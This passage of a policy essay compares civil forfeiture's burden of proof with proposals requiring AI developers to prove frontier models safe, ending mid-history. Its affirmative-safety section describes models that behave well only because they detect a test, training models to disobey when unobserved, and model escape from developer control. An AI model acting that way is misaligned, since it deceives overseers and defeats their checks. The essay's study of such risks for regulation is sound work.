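# Civil forfeiture's reversed burden of proof and the question of who must prove an AI model safe

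## Who has to prove what in civil forfeiture and in AI law

Civil forfeiture is a court case against property rather than against a person. A government can use it to take permanent ownership of cash, a car or a house that it links to a crime, without first convicting anyone. For much of American history, the government used it mainly in piracy, customs and revenue cases, where the owner of an offending ship was often abroad and out of a court's reach. Its present scale dates from 1984, when Congress made it a tool of drug enforcement, according to the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents owners and campaigns against the practice.

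Much of the argument about civil forfeiture is about proof, because owners often have to prove their innocence to get their property back. Some proposals for AI law would similarly require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to show that a model is safe before they release it or while they keep it in use. Whoever has the burden of proof loses when there isn't enough evidence, and there can be little evidence about what a new model might do.

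The comparison between the two fields is only an analogy. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted safety laws for frontier models. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine finds that all three laws share the same core template, which is disclosure. None of them is based on forfeiture.

### One seizure, from search to judgment

In October 2020, police in Rochester, New York, searched two homes on the same morning because they believed a man was dealing drugs. They found narcotics in one. In the other, the apartment of his then girlfriend, Cristal Starling, they found nothing illegal but did find $8,040 in cash. Starling ran a food cart and, according to the Institute for Justice, which later represented her, had been saving for a food truck. The police took the money as the boyfriend's drug proceeds and passed it to the federal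 Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), under a programme that returns part of such money to the local agencies that help seize it.

Officers can seize property with only probable cause, meaning a reasonable ground for linking it to crime. To keep it, the government must sue or at least threaten to. Starling's case was titled *United States of America v. $8,040 United States Currency*. The cash was the defendant, and Starling had to enter the case as a claimant before she could say anything in it.

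Congress set out the steps in the U.S. Code's *General rules for civil forfeiture proceedings* (2022), at section 983 of title 18. The agency must first write to people with an interest in the property within 60 days of the seizure, or within 90 days when, as in Rochester, local police made the seizure and handed the property over. The letter gives a deadline for filing a claim, which must be at least 35 days after the mailing date. A claim is a sworn statement that identifies the property and the claimant's interest in it. It needs no particular form and no bond. If nobody files one, the agency can declare the property forfeit without a judge reviewing the case.

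Starling filed her claim without a lawyer. The claim stopped the administrative process and gave the government 90 days to start a court case or return the money. The government can also keep property by obtaining a criminal indictment that lists it. In this case, it filed a complaint in federal court. Under the *Rules of Civil Procedure*, as printed in the U.S. Reports, such a complaint must describe the property, name the forfeiture statute and state facts detailed enough to support a reasonable belief that the government will be able to meet its burden at trial. Section 983 bars a court from dismissing the complaint for lack of adequate evidence at the time of filing.

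The owner must then file a second claim with the court, because the one filed with the agency does not count there. Starling had 30 days from service of the complaint to file hers, and then 20 days to answer the government's allegations. She did not realise that she needed a second claim, and she missed the deadline. The government asked for a default judgment, which a court can enter when one side has not filed what it should, and the district court granted it. By then the boyfriend had been acquitted of the drug charges that supposedly justified the seizure.

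If Starling had filed in time, the court would have heard evidence from both sides and decided between them. The government would have tried to tie the cash to drug sales, and she would have given her account of the savings. She would have had no general right to a lawyer. The statute provides for one only if a claimant cannot afford counsel and either already has an appointed lawyer in a related criminal case or stands to lose a primary residence. She also could not have got the money back during the case on grounds of hardship, because hardship release excludes cash unless it belongs to a legitimate business.

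She appealed instead. In *U.S. v. Starling* (2023), the Second Circuit threw out the default judgment. It held that the district court should have read her letters as a request to lift the default and file late, and should have applied the more forgiving "good cause" test used for such requests in other civil suits. The case went back to the lower court, and according to the Institute for Justice, the DEA agreed in January 2024 to return the money. By then more than three years had passed, and no court had weighed the evidence on where the $8,040 came from.

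### Burdens and standards

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point before the other side has to respond. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, so whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced or missing.

The standard of proof, which is a separate matter, is how convinced the decision-maker has to be. Most civil cases use preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is stricter, and criminal courts use the strictest standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Probable cause is lower than all of these.

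Suppose Starling's case had reached trial and the evidence on each side was equally strong. She would keep the money if the government had the burden of persuasion, and lose it if she did. The standard of proof can also change the outcome. Courts do not put numbers on these standards, but imagine a judge who thinks it 60 percent likely that the cash came from drugs. The government would win if it had to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, but would very probably lose if it had to do so by clear and convincing evidence, even though it bears the burden either way. People arguing about "the burden of proof" in forfeiture, and lately in AI, often conflate who must prove the case with how strong the proof must be.

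### The federal rule before and after 2000

The older federal rule is section 1615 of the customs title of the U.S. Code (Title 19), which derives from a customs act of 1890. It covers suits to forfeit vessels, vehicles, aircraft, merchandise or baggage seized under the laws on import duties. The government must first satisfy the court that it had probable cause to bring the suit. After that, "the burden of proof shall lie upon such claimant". In 1935 Congress added rules that make some facts easier for the government to prove. For example, a boat found near a "hovering vessel" in circumstances that suggest contact is presumed to have visited it unless the claimant shows otherwise.

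Other statutes had the same order of proof. In a Fifth Circuit case under a 1984 law on vehicle theft, the government established probable cause. The claimant, Rodrigo Ramirez, had the burden of persuasion on his defence that he was an innocent owner, but he offered no evidence for it. The court entered judgment for the government, although nobody had proved more than probable cause. As late as 2000, the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Waxman, Robinson and Simotas, 2000) stated the rule in the Supreme Court that the burden shifted to the claimant once the government demonstrated probable cause. Owners had argued that this denied them due process, but the Eleventh Circuit rejected the argument in *United States of America v. One Beechcraft King Air 300 Aircraft*, in line with several other federal appeals courts.

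Congress changed the rule in the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000, the source of section 983. The government now has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the property is subject to forfeiture. If it claims that someone used the property to commit a crime, it must also prove a "substantial connection" between the two. It may use evidence gathered after filing the complaint. An earlier version of the bill, *HR 1658*, would have required clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard.

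An owner who claims innocence must still prove it by a preponderance of the evidence. A claimant who argues that losing the property would be grossly disproportionate to the offence must also still prove that by the same standard.

The Act also has exemptions, and they are broad. Section 983 does not apply to forfeitures under:

- the Tariff Act of 1930 and the rest of title 19, the customs title;
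- the Internal Revenue Code;
- the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act;
- the Trading with the Enemy Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the North Korea Sanctions Enforcement Act of 2016;
- a 1917 provision on illegal arms exports.

In those cases the owner cannot count on the 2000 Act's burden of proof, its innocent-owner defence or its deadlines, and the rules depend on the particular statute. For customs seizures that still means section 1615, which FEAR, a forfeiture advocacy group, lists as the burden rule in "customs carve-out cases". An importer who loses a shipment under the tariff laws today may therefore face the order of proof that Congress abandoned for drug money. The laws that kept their exemption mostly regulate trade, tax, food, medicines and sanctions, and some of them look much more like product regulation than drug enforcement.

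### What "reversed burden" can mean

People who say that forfeiture reverses the burden of proof may have any of three things in mind, and they call for different remedies.

One is the formal rule on who must prove the main question, whether the property is subject to forfeiture. Section 1615 reverses that burden, but since 2000 the burden has not been reversed in most federal cases, including Starling's. If she had reached trial and told the court that the cash came from her food cart, she would have been denying the government's case rather than raising a defence. She would have been wise to bring bank records or receipts, but the government would still have had to persuade the court that the money was drug proceeds.

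The innocent-owner defence applies only once the owner accepts, or the court finds, that the property is linked to crime. The owner then argues that somebody else was responsible. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), Detroit police had caught Tina Bennis's husband with a prostitute in the family car. She contested the forfeiture, saying she had not known what he was doing. The Supreme Court ruled against her, holding that due process did not oblige a state to offer an innocent-owner defence. The Institute for Justice's *Innocent Owner Protections* recounts that Congress created a federal defence four years later, partly in response to the ruling.

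Under the federal version, a person who owned the property at the time of the crime must prove either that they did not know of the illegal conduct, or that they did all that could reasonably be expected to stop that use of the property once they learned of it. Telling the police and withdrawing permission to use the property may count as doing so. The law does not require steps that the owner reasonably believes would put someone in physical danger. The test is harder for a person who acquired the property after the crime, who must generally have paid for it and have had no reasonable cause to believe it was subject to forfeiture.

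States differ on who carries this burden. In the Institute for Justice's 2026 count, 25 states and the federal government make owners prove their innocence for all kinds of property, and six more states do so for some kinds. In the other 19 states and Washington, DC, the government must prove that the owner was not innocent.

How hard the defence is to prove depends a lot on who hears it. In 2016 Albuquerque police seized Arlene Harjo's car because her son had allegedly driven it while drunk. A city hearing officer ruled against her because the son had earlier convictions for drunk driving, and said her trust in him had been "misplaced". The convictions were years old, and he had borrowed the car dozens of times without incident. Harjo had no part in the offence, but she lost because the officer thought she should have foreseen it. A federal court later struck down the city's programme, in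 part because it placed the burden on owners. The Institute for Justice, an advocacy group, calls the burden "almost impossible", which probably overstates the difficulty for an owner who has records or a credible witness. But an owner with neither may have only her own word to prove that she did not know.

The last kind of reversal comes from deadlines, regardless of who must persuade the judge. An owner must act twice, on time, or lose by default, and the government then never has to meet its burden of proof. The formal rule favored Starling, but she still lost her money for a time. In an Indiana sample described in the Institute for Justice's *Civil Forfeiture and Due Process*, defaults decided three out of four of the cases that ended in forfeiture. In a passage that Atlanta Black Star (2023) quotes, the Second Circuit criticized "lax notice requirements" that let the government start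 the owner's time to respond with ordinary mail and a posting on a website that few citizens have reason to know about.

The deadlines also bind the government, which makes the federal scheme less one-sided than it first looks. If the agency sends its notice late, it must return the property, though it may start forfeiture proceedings again later. If the government neither files a complaint nor obtains an indictment within 90 days of a claim, it must release the property and may take no further civil forfeiture action against it over the same offence. Owners are still at a disadvantage because most have never dealt with a forfeiture notice before, while agencies handle forfeitures routinely.

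A legislature could therefore put every formal burden of proof on the government and still leave most of the burden reversed in practice. Nineteen states require the government to disprove an owner's innocence, which helps owners who get to court but does nothing by itself for those who never file a claim.

### What the law requires of AI developers

US law on frontier models has no counterpart to section 1615. The three state statutes share most of their definitions. A frontier model is trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which has more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. The laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single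 incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses, how it applies safeguards and how it secures the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). Before or when it deploys a new model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results and says how far outside evaluators took part. About every three months, it must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false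 or misleading statements about any of this. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows the same pattern after the amendments in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois became the third state on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The full text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The main differences are these:

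| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statement from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that one occurred |
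| Filing needed to develop, deploy or operate a model | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Proof of safety before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |

All three shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

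New York and Illinois require large developers to have a current disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, but neither state's provision requires them to prove that the model is safe. A developer that files nothing is in breach from the first day. The statement covers the company's name, its addresses, its principal owners and the people whom officials can contact, so a developer could complete it without having tested the model.

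The Illinois audit comes closer. Each year an independent auditor, who has no financial interest in the developer and whose fee does not depend on the result, must examine whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls. Because the section also requires the developer to follow its own framework, the audit should catch a company that promises safeguards and then skips them. The auditor does not judge whether the safeguards are good enough, so a developer that faithfully follows a modest framework passes.

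In forfeiture terms, these laws impose something like a burden of production. Developers have to produce documents on time and without falsehoods. Neither they nor the government bear a burden of persuasion on safety, because the developer, rather than an official, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If California's Attorney General sues over a missing report or a developer's failure to follow its own framework, SB 53 sets no special burden of proof, so the ordinary civil rule should apply and the state would have to prove the violation.

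SB 53 shifts the burden of proof in only one place, its protection for whistleblowers. An employee who sues for retaliation must first show by a preponderance of the evidence that protected activity contributed to the company's action. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. Section 1615 follows a similar order, but its initial showing, probable cause, is easier to make than the employee's. California's legislators evidently knew how to write a reversed burden into an AI law, but they did not include one for the release of models.

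The omission fits the aim of SB 53. The California Assembly's analysis described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, the earlier frontier-model bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains SB 53 as a response to a shortage of evidence. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own risk management, makes them disclose the basis for it and gives public bodies some means of checking it. On this account, the law is meant to produce evidence that could later support a stricter rule.

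The federal government has gone no further. In 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, the White House briefly considered a mandatory review. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process in which models with significant security implications would be released "after they've been proven safe". Such a process would have put the burden of persuasion on developers. The order that followed in June set up only a voluntary framework, under which companies may give the government access to their models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

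## The case for making the developer prove safety

Hassett's phrase "proven safe" sums up a view held by many AI researchers, some legislators and at least one leading AI company. They think a developer should have to convince an outside party that a powerful model is safe, and that the decision should go against the developer if the evidence is thin. One of the main arguments for this view is much older than AI, and defenders of civil forfeiture also use it.

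### Who has the evidence

Whoever brings a case normally has to prove it. Courts sometimes make an exception for facts that one side can prove easily and the other can hardly prove at all. For example, a person on trial for practising medicine without a licence may have to produce the licence, which is easy to do. Otherwise, the prosecutor would have to prove that none exists.

Defenders of forfeiture reason about cash in the same way. Cristal Starling knew whether her $8,040 came from a food cart. She could probably find receipts, tax returns or a regular customer to support her account, while the police had only the money and their suspicions about her boyfriend. The argument is stronger for the innocent-owner defence, because the government would otherwise have to prove what was in an owner's mind. Courts have also worried about collusion. In *Bennis*, the Supreme Court drew on *Van Oster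 v. Kansas*, a 1926 case about a car that someone other than its owner used to carry liquor. The Court had reasoned in *Van Oster* that a strict rule makes evasion harder, because judges do not have to decide whether the owner colluded with the wrongdoer.

The developer of a frontier model is in a similar position to the owner. Its staff chose the training data, ran the tests and saw the failures. They can also run the model with its safeguards switched off, which outsiders usually cannot. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) points out that high-risk industries with mature safety systems already put the burden of proof on the developer or manufacturer. The AI company Anthropic (2026) proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework* that developers publish risk reports complete enough for a reader to reach much the same conclusion about the danger as someone with access to everything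 the company knows. Only a person with that access could check whether a report meets that standard.

Starling, though, knew where her money came from, which was a matter of past fact. A developer knows how it trained a model and what the tests found, but it may have little better idea than anyone else whether the model will help somebody build a weapon next year. The argument from information is therefore a good reason to make developers hand over what they have. It is a weaker reason to rule against them when nobody knows the answer, and critics who want that outcome need other arguments.

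### Absent defendants, profits and victims

The strongest defence of civil forfeiture is that it can take the property of criminals whom no court can convict. Stefan Cassella, a former federal prosecutor, made this argument in *The Case for Civil Forfeiture* (2008). A criminal court can order forfeiture only after a conviction, so it cannot take the money of a suspect who has died, fled abroad or never been identified. It also normally cannot take property that belongs to someone other than the defendant. For example, a courier driving with $200,000 in the spare tyre may tell the police that the money is not his and that he does not know whose it is. Prosecutors may then have nobody to charge, and no owner comes forward.

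A case against property can recover money for victims without a criminal conviction, as it did after Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in 2008. Investigators found that one investor, Jeffry Picower, had taken out billions of dollars more than he put in. Picower died in 2009 without having been charged with a crime, and his widow said he had known nothing of the fraud. In 2010 his estate agreed to give up $7.2 billion, about $2.2 billion of it to the federal government through civil forfeiture. That $2.2 billion made up more than half of the fund from which the Justice Department later paid some 40,000 victims.

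Prosecutors also argue that prison alone does little to a drug organisation, which can replace a dealer within days. Taking its cash, cars and houses removes the reason for the business. If the government could take the cash only after a conviction, crime would stay profitable for those who planned well enough to avoid one.

These are good reasons to let a government sue property, but they have much less bearing on who should have to prove the case. Picower's estate settled ten years after Congress moved the main burden to the government, so forfeiture's most impressive recovery did not depend on a reversed burden.

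Forfeiture's rationale, that the law acts against property because it cannot reach the person, has a rough counterpart in AI. A rule on releases would restrict the model because a lawsuit against the company might come too late or recover too little. A developer whose model contributed to a catastrophe could easily owe more in damages than it could pay, and damages would not bring back anyone who died. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness but thinks liability alone will not ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage and agrees because the incentives do not line up.

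### Irreversible harm and fast-moving models

A government that wrongly keeps $8,040 can repay it with interest, but nobody can undo an engineered epidemic. Anthropic says it concentrates on a few dangers partly because the harm from them could be severe and difficult to reverse. Supporters conclude that when the evidence is balanced, the developer should delay the model's release. The developer can still release it later, although people lose the use of it in the meantime.

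A clean record does not prove that a system is safe either. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had eroded the seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights that returned safely. Feynman argued that the erosion showed the seals were not working as designed, and that earlier luck did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers fully understood the fault. Frontier models also behave in unexpected ways, and their developers do not fully understand why.

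The other argument that applies especially to AI is about speed. If the government had to prove that a model was dangerous, its testers would have to find the danger first, in limited time and by trying only a small fraction of the things that millions of users will try. If they found nothing, the model would be released, even if they had missed a danger because they had only a week to test.

The next model arrives soon afterwards. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now write most of the software at the big AI companies. Congress can take four years to pass a law. AI progress may also be speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines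 plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Putting the burden of proof on developers shifts the harm from slow testing onto them. A company has a strong reason to pay for testers, build better tests and answer questions quickly if it cannot release its model until somebody has checked it. It has less reason to hurry if the model is already on sale.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought binding rules were premature, because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and rules written too early could have missed the real dangers while creating useless paperwork. The company therefore supported disclosure laws. Amodei says he changed his mind because the risks had arrived, above all the threat that Anthropic's Mythos model posed to computer security.

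### Affirmative safety, step by step

Under affirmative safety, a developer must present evidence that its activities keep risk below a set threshold. Wasil and colleagues describe how this rule could work for AI.

The regulator starts by listing kinds of harm and setting the highest acceptable chance of each. Their examples are:

| Harm | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled biological weapons; AI-enabled cyberattacks; widespread loss of control; other major threats to national security | 1 in 100,000 |
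| Misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions; widespread discrimination | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unprecedented concentration of power; sudden economic shock | 1 in 1,000 |

They stress that the figures are only illustrations. They also don't specify whether the chance is per model, per year or over a model's lifetime, and a regulator would have to settle that before anyone could comply. Nuclear regulation, which they use as a precedent, is more exact and requires a reactor's designer to show that serious core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

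The developer then has to assemble evidence that its work stays under each threshold. Some of it comes from the model's outputs. Testers attack the model to make it misbehave, and the results are stronger evidence if the attacks are numerous and varied. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice helps train a model for a task the novice does not fully understand, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or only learned to give answers that look right to a novice.

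A model could still behave well only because it detects a test, so developers would also offer evidence from its internal workings. To check the tools used to gather this evidence, Wasil and colleagues suggest taking 100 models whose outputs are identical on a chosen set of inputs and training an unknown number of them to disobey whenever nobody is watching closely. Developers who claim to understand a model's internal reasoning should be able to identify the deceptive models without relying on their behavior. Evidence from the training process could also help, especially if a developer had a mathematical guarantee that its method produces models with certain safe properties.

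The rest of the evidence is about the company. It covers whether a thief could steal the model's weights, whether staff report problems and managers act on them, and whether the company would notice an emergency in time and could withdraw the model. Nuclear inspectors already ask questions like these. They review past decisions, interview workers and watch them follow procedures.

Finally, the regulator reviews all of this and decides whether the developer has kept the risks low enough. A lack of clear evidence of danger is not enough for approval. If the developer cannot explain how an important part of the system works, the regulator counts that against the developer, because ignorance is itself a source of risk. The US government's main guidance on AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is much weaker because it is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk.

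Wasil and colleagues specify a threshold for risk but not a standard of proof for showing that a model falls below it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a model's risk of causing a biological catastrophe is 1 in a million, and a 40 percent chance that the developer has misunderstood the model and the risk is 1 in 100. The developer would meet a preponderance-of-the-evidence standard, because the risk is more likely than not to be below the threshold of 1 in 100,000. But the overall chance of catastrophe, averaged across both possibilities, is about 1 in 250. A law that set the threshold without a standard of proof could let that model through.

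Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that much of the evidence did not yet exist. They said that research on how models work internally had produced nothing that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that nobody knew how to guarantee that a powerful model would report its beliefs accurately. How far developers can meet the test now is a separate question from whether they should be required to meet it.

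### Drugs and aircraft

Supporters often point to two industries in which companies already carry this burden.

Before 1938, an American drug company could sell a new medicine without testing it for safety, and the government could act only afterwards. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved a sulfa drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and the product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Federal inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

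The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act followed in 1938. It required the maker of a new drug to file an application with reports of tests done to show that the drug was safe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or left too little information to judge. The company therefore had the burden of proof, but the default was in its favour, because if the agency did nothing for 60 days, the application usually took effect and the company could start selling. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

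Congress reversed the default in 1962. A drug maker must now wait for approval, so a drug stays off the market if the FDA does not act. The company must also prove that the drug works, with "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations, which has usually meant at least two clinical trials. The FDA rejects a drug that lacks this evidence, even if nobody has shown that it does any harm. The agency weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for the patients who would take it, so it can approve a cancer drug with side effects that it would not accept in a headache pill.

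Aircraft makers have to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets its airworthiness standards. They submit drawings, calculations and test results, and put the aircraft through flight tests. For large airliners, any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance defines as about one in a billion per hour of flight. If the evidence satisfies the agency, it certifies the design. The FAA can still ground an aircraft after approving it. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 and grounded it in 2019 after two crashes abroad.

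Amodei compares frontier models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and takes the FAA as his template. Cars do not fit very well, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator looks for defects after they go on sale. Amodei is ambivalent about drug regulation. In the same essay he complains that drug approval typically takes seven or eight years, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail or prove unsafe, and he wants the FDA to speed up for medicines that AI helps to discover. A review that long would be far too slow for AI, because a model may be out of date within a year. The FAA also has a large body of agreed tests, built up over decades of flights and accidents, and a new AI regulator would have to start with far fewer.

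### Earlier proposals

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale made one of the clearest proposals for AI, which they called "unlawfulness by default". A high-risk system would be illegal until its developer showed that it was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate and that it had a legitimate purpose and legal basis. They were thinking mainly of systems that make decisions about people. A catastrophe from a frontier model is a different sort of harm, but the burden of proof would work the same way.

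California's SB 1047 began with a similar idea. In the version that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, a developer had to determine before training a covered model whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one. Developers that could were exempt from most of the bill's other duties, while the rest had to secure the model, be able to shut it down fully and follow a safety protocol. Even this draft did not require a licence, since the developer made the determination itself and certified it to the state under penalty of perjury. By the time Newsom vetoed the bill, legislators had replaced much of this with a duty to take reasonable care. CSIS found a similar pattern in its survey of state proposals up to June 2026, in which the strictest had made little progress and the ones that passed mostly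 matched what the industry already did.

### What the current proposals would make developers show

Anthropic's framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, if they also have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers.

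Such a company would have to test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would publish a summary of the results and, at least every six months, an assessment of the risk that remained after its safeguards. An independent evaluator would get the unredacted reports and access to the company's most capable models, and would say publicly whether the company had judged the risk correctly. Anthropic suggests public or pooled funding so that evaluators wouldn't have to depend on any one developer for income.

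A government agency could then act if the developer failed to publish what it had to, if it used an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if either the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers these powers as options, along with limits that legislators could place on them, such as barring the agency from acting on its own view of the risk or requiring it to go to court first.

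Amodei's essay, published with the framework, goes further in one sentence. He writes that the release of frontier models should be "blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high standards of safety. His summary of the proposal a few lines later is closer to the framework, because it ties the power to block or reverse a release to a finding that the model presents unacceptable risks. The two wordings give different results when good tests are inconclusive. The developer loses under the first, because the model has not clearly met a high standard, but under the second the model probably stays on the market, because nobody has found an unacceptable risk. The framework would therefore give developers a heavy burden of production but leave much of the burden of persuasion with whoever wants to stop the release.

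By November Amodei wanted more, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier". *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the essay, describes what these principles would require. Developers would have to assess each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, well before any release. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could use a defined administrative process to stop a training run or a release. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do, with much the same access as employees.

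The fifth principle comes closest to a full burden of proof. Amodei would have a qualified agency block models that reach certain capability levels unless their safety and security match those levels. Dangerous capability would then be enough to stop a model, and the developer would presumably have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Parekh calls the combined effect close to a licence to train, even where there is no imminent risk.

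Under the speed limit, a company would instead have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself, as The Straits Times reported. The wait would give people time to find problems, but it would end whether or not the developer had proved the model safe. Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was unsatisfactory by then. This is a form of affirmative safety, though Anthropic itself judges whether the work is satisfactory.

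OpenAI's leaders published a similar position on the same day. According to Parekh, they want shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, with companies raising those limits only as they prove their safeguards work. The proposal includes no role for government and no means of enforcement.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a narrower bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would give developers a "duty of care" to design their most capable models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it deems unsafe (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The commerce secretary could also request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test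 its products (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*).

A developer would therefore have to prove that it had been careful, which is easier than proving that its model is safe, because a careful company can still build a dangerous model. It is less clear who would have to prove what if the government blocked a release. The company would have to go to court, as a claimant does in forfeiture, but that alone does not settle who would bear the burden of persuasion. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had published no text when the terms became public in September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of that month.

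The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is much stricter. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Developing such a system would be illegal, whatever evidence of safety the developer had. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

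The bill would pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The summary does not specify what they would have to prove, or to what standard, because the agency would decide that later. Until then, a developer with excellent evidence would have nobody to submit it to. The pause would make the agency's inaction count against the developer, as the FDA's has counted against drug makers since 1962. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature, and he said in September that existing powers were adequate.

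## The case for leaving the burden on the government

Many people think that whoever wants to take something from someone else should have to prove that taking it is justified. Critics of civil forfeiture apply this principle to cash and cars, and opponents of AI licensing apply it to AI models. Opponents of licensing also make arguments about the limits of testing and the harm caused by delay.

### From ships to roadside cash

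In July 1789 the first Congress passed a customs law that let officers seize ships and goods to enforce import duties. Those duties paid for most of the federal government, and a smuggler's ship was often its owner's only property within reach of an American court. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1844 when it upheld the forfeiture of the brig *Malek Adhel*, whose captain had attacked other vessels without the owners' knowledge. The Court said that taking the ship could be the only adequate way to suppress the offence.

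Legislators then used forfeiture for other purposes. In the nineteenth century the government took distilleries that evaded the tax on spirits, and during Prohibition it took cars that carried liquor. In 1970 Congress allowed the forfeiture of vehicles, boats and aircraft used in the drug trade. It added drug money in 1978, and land and houses in 1984. Even the reform Act of 2000, which moved the main burden of proof to the government, extended civil forfeiture to the proceeds of many other crimes.

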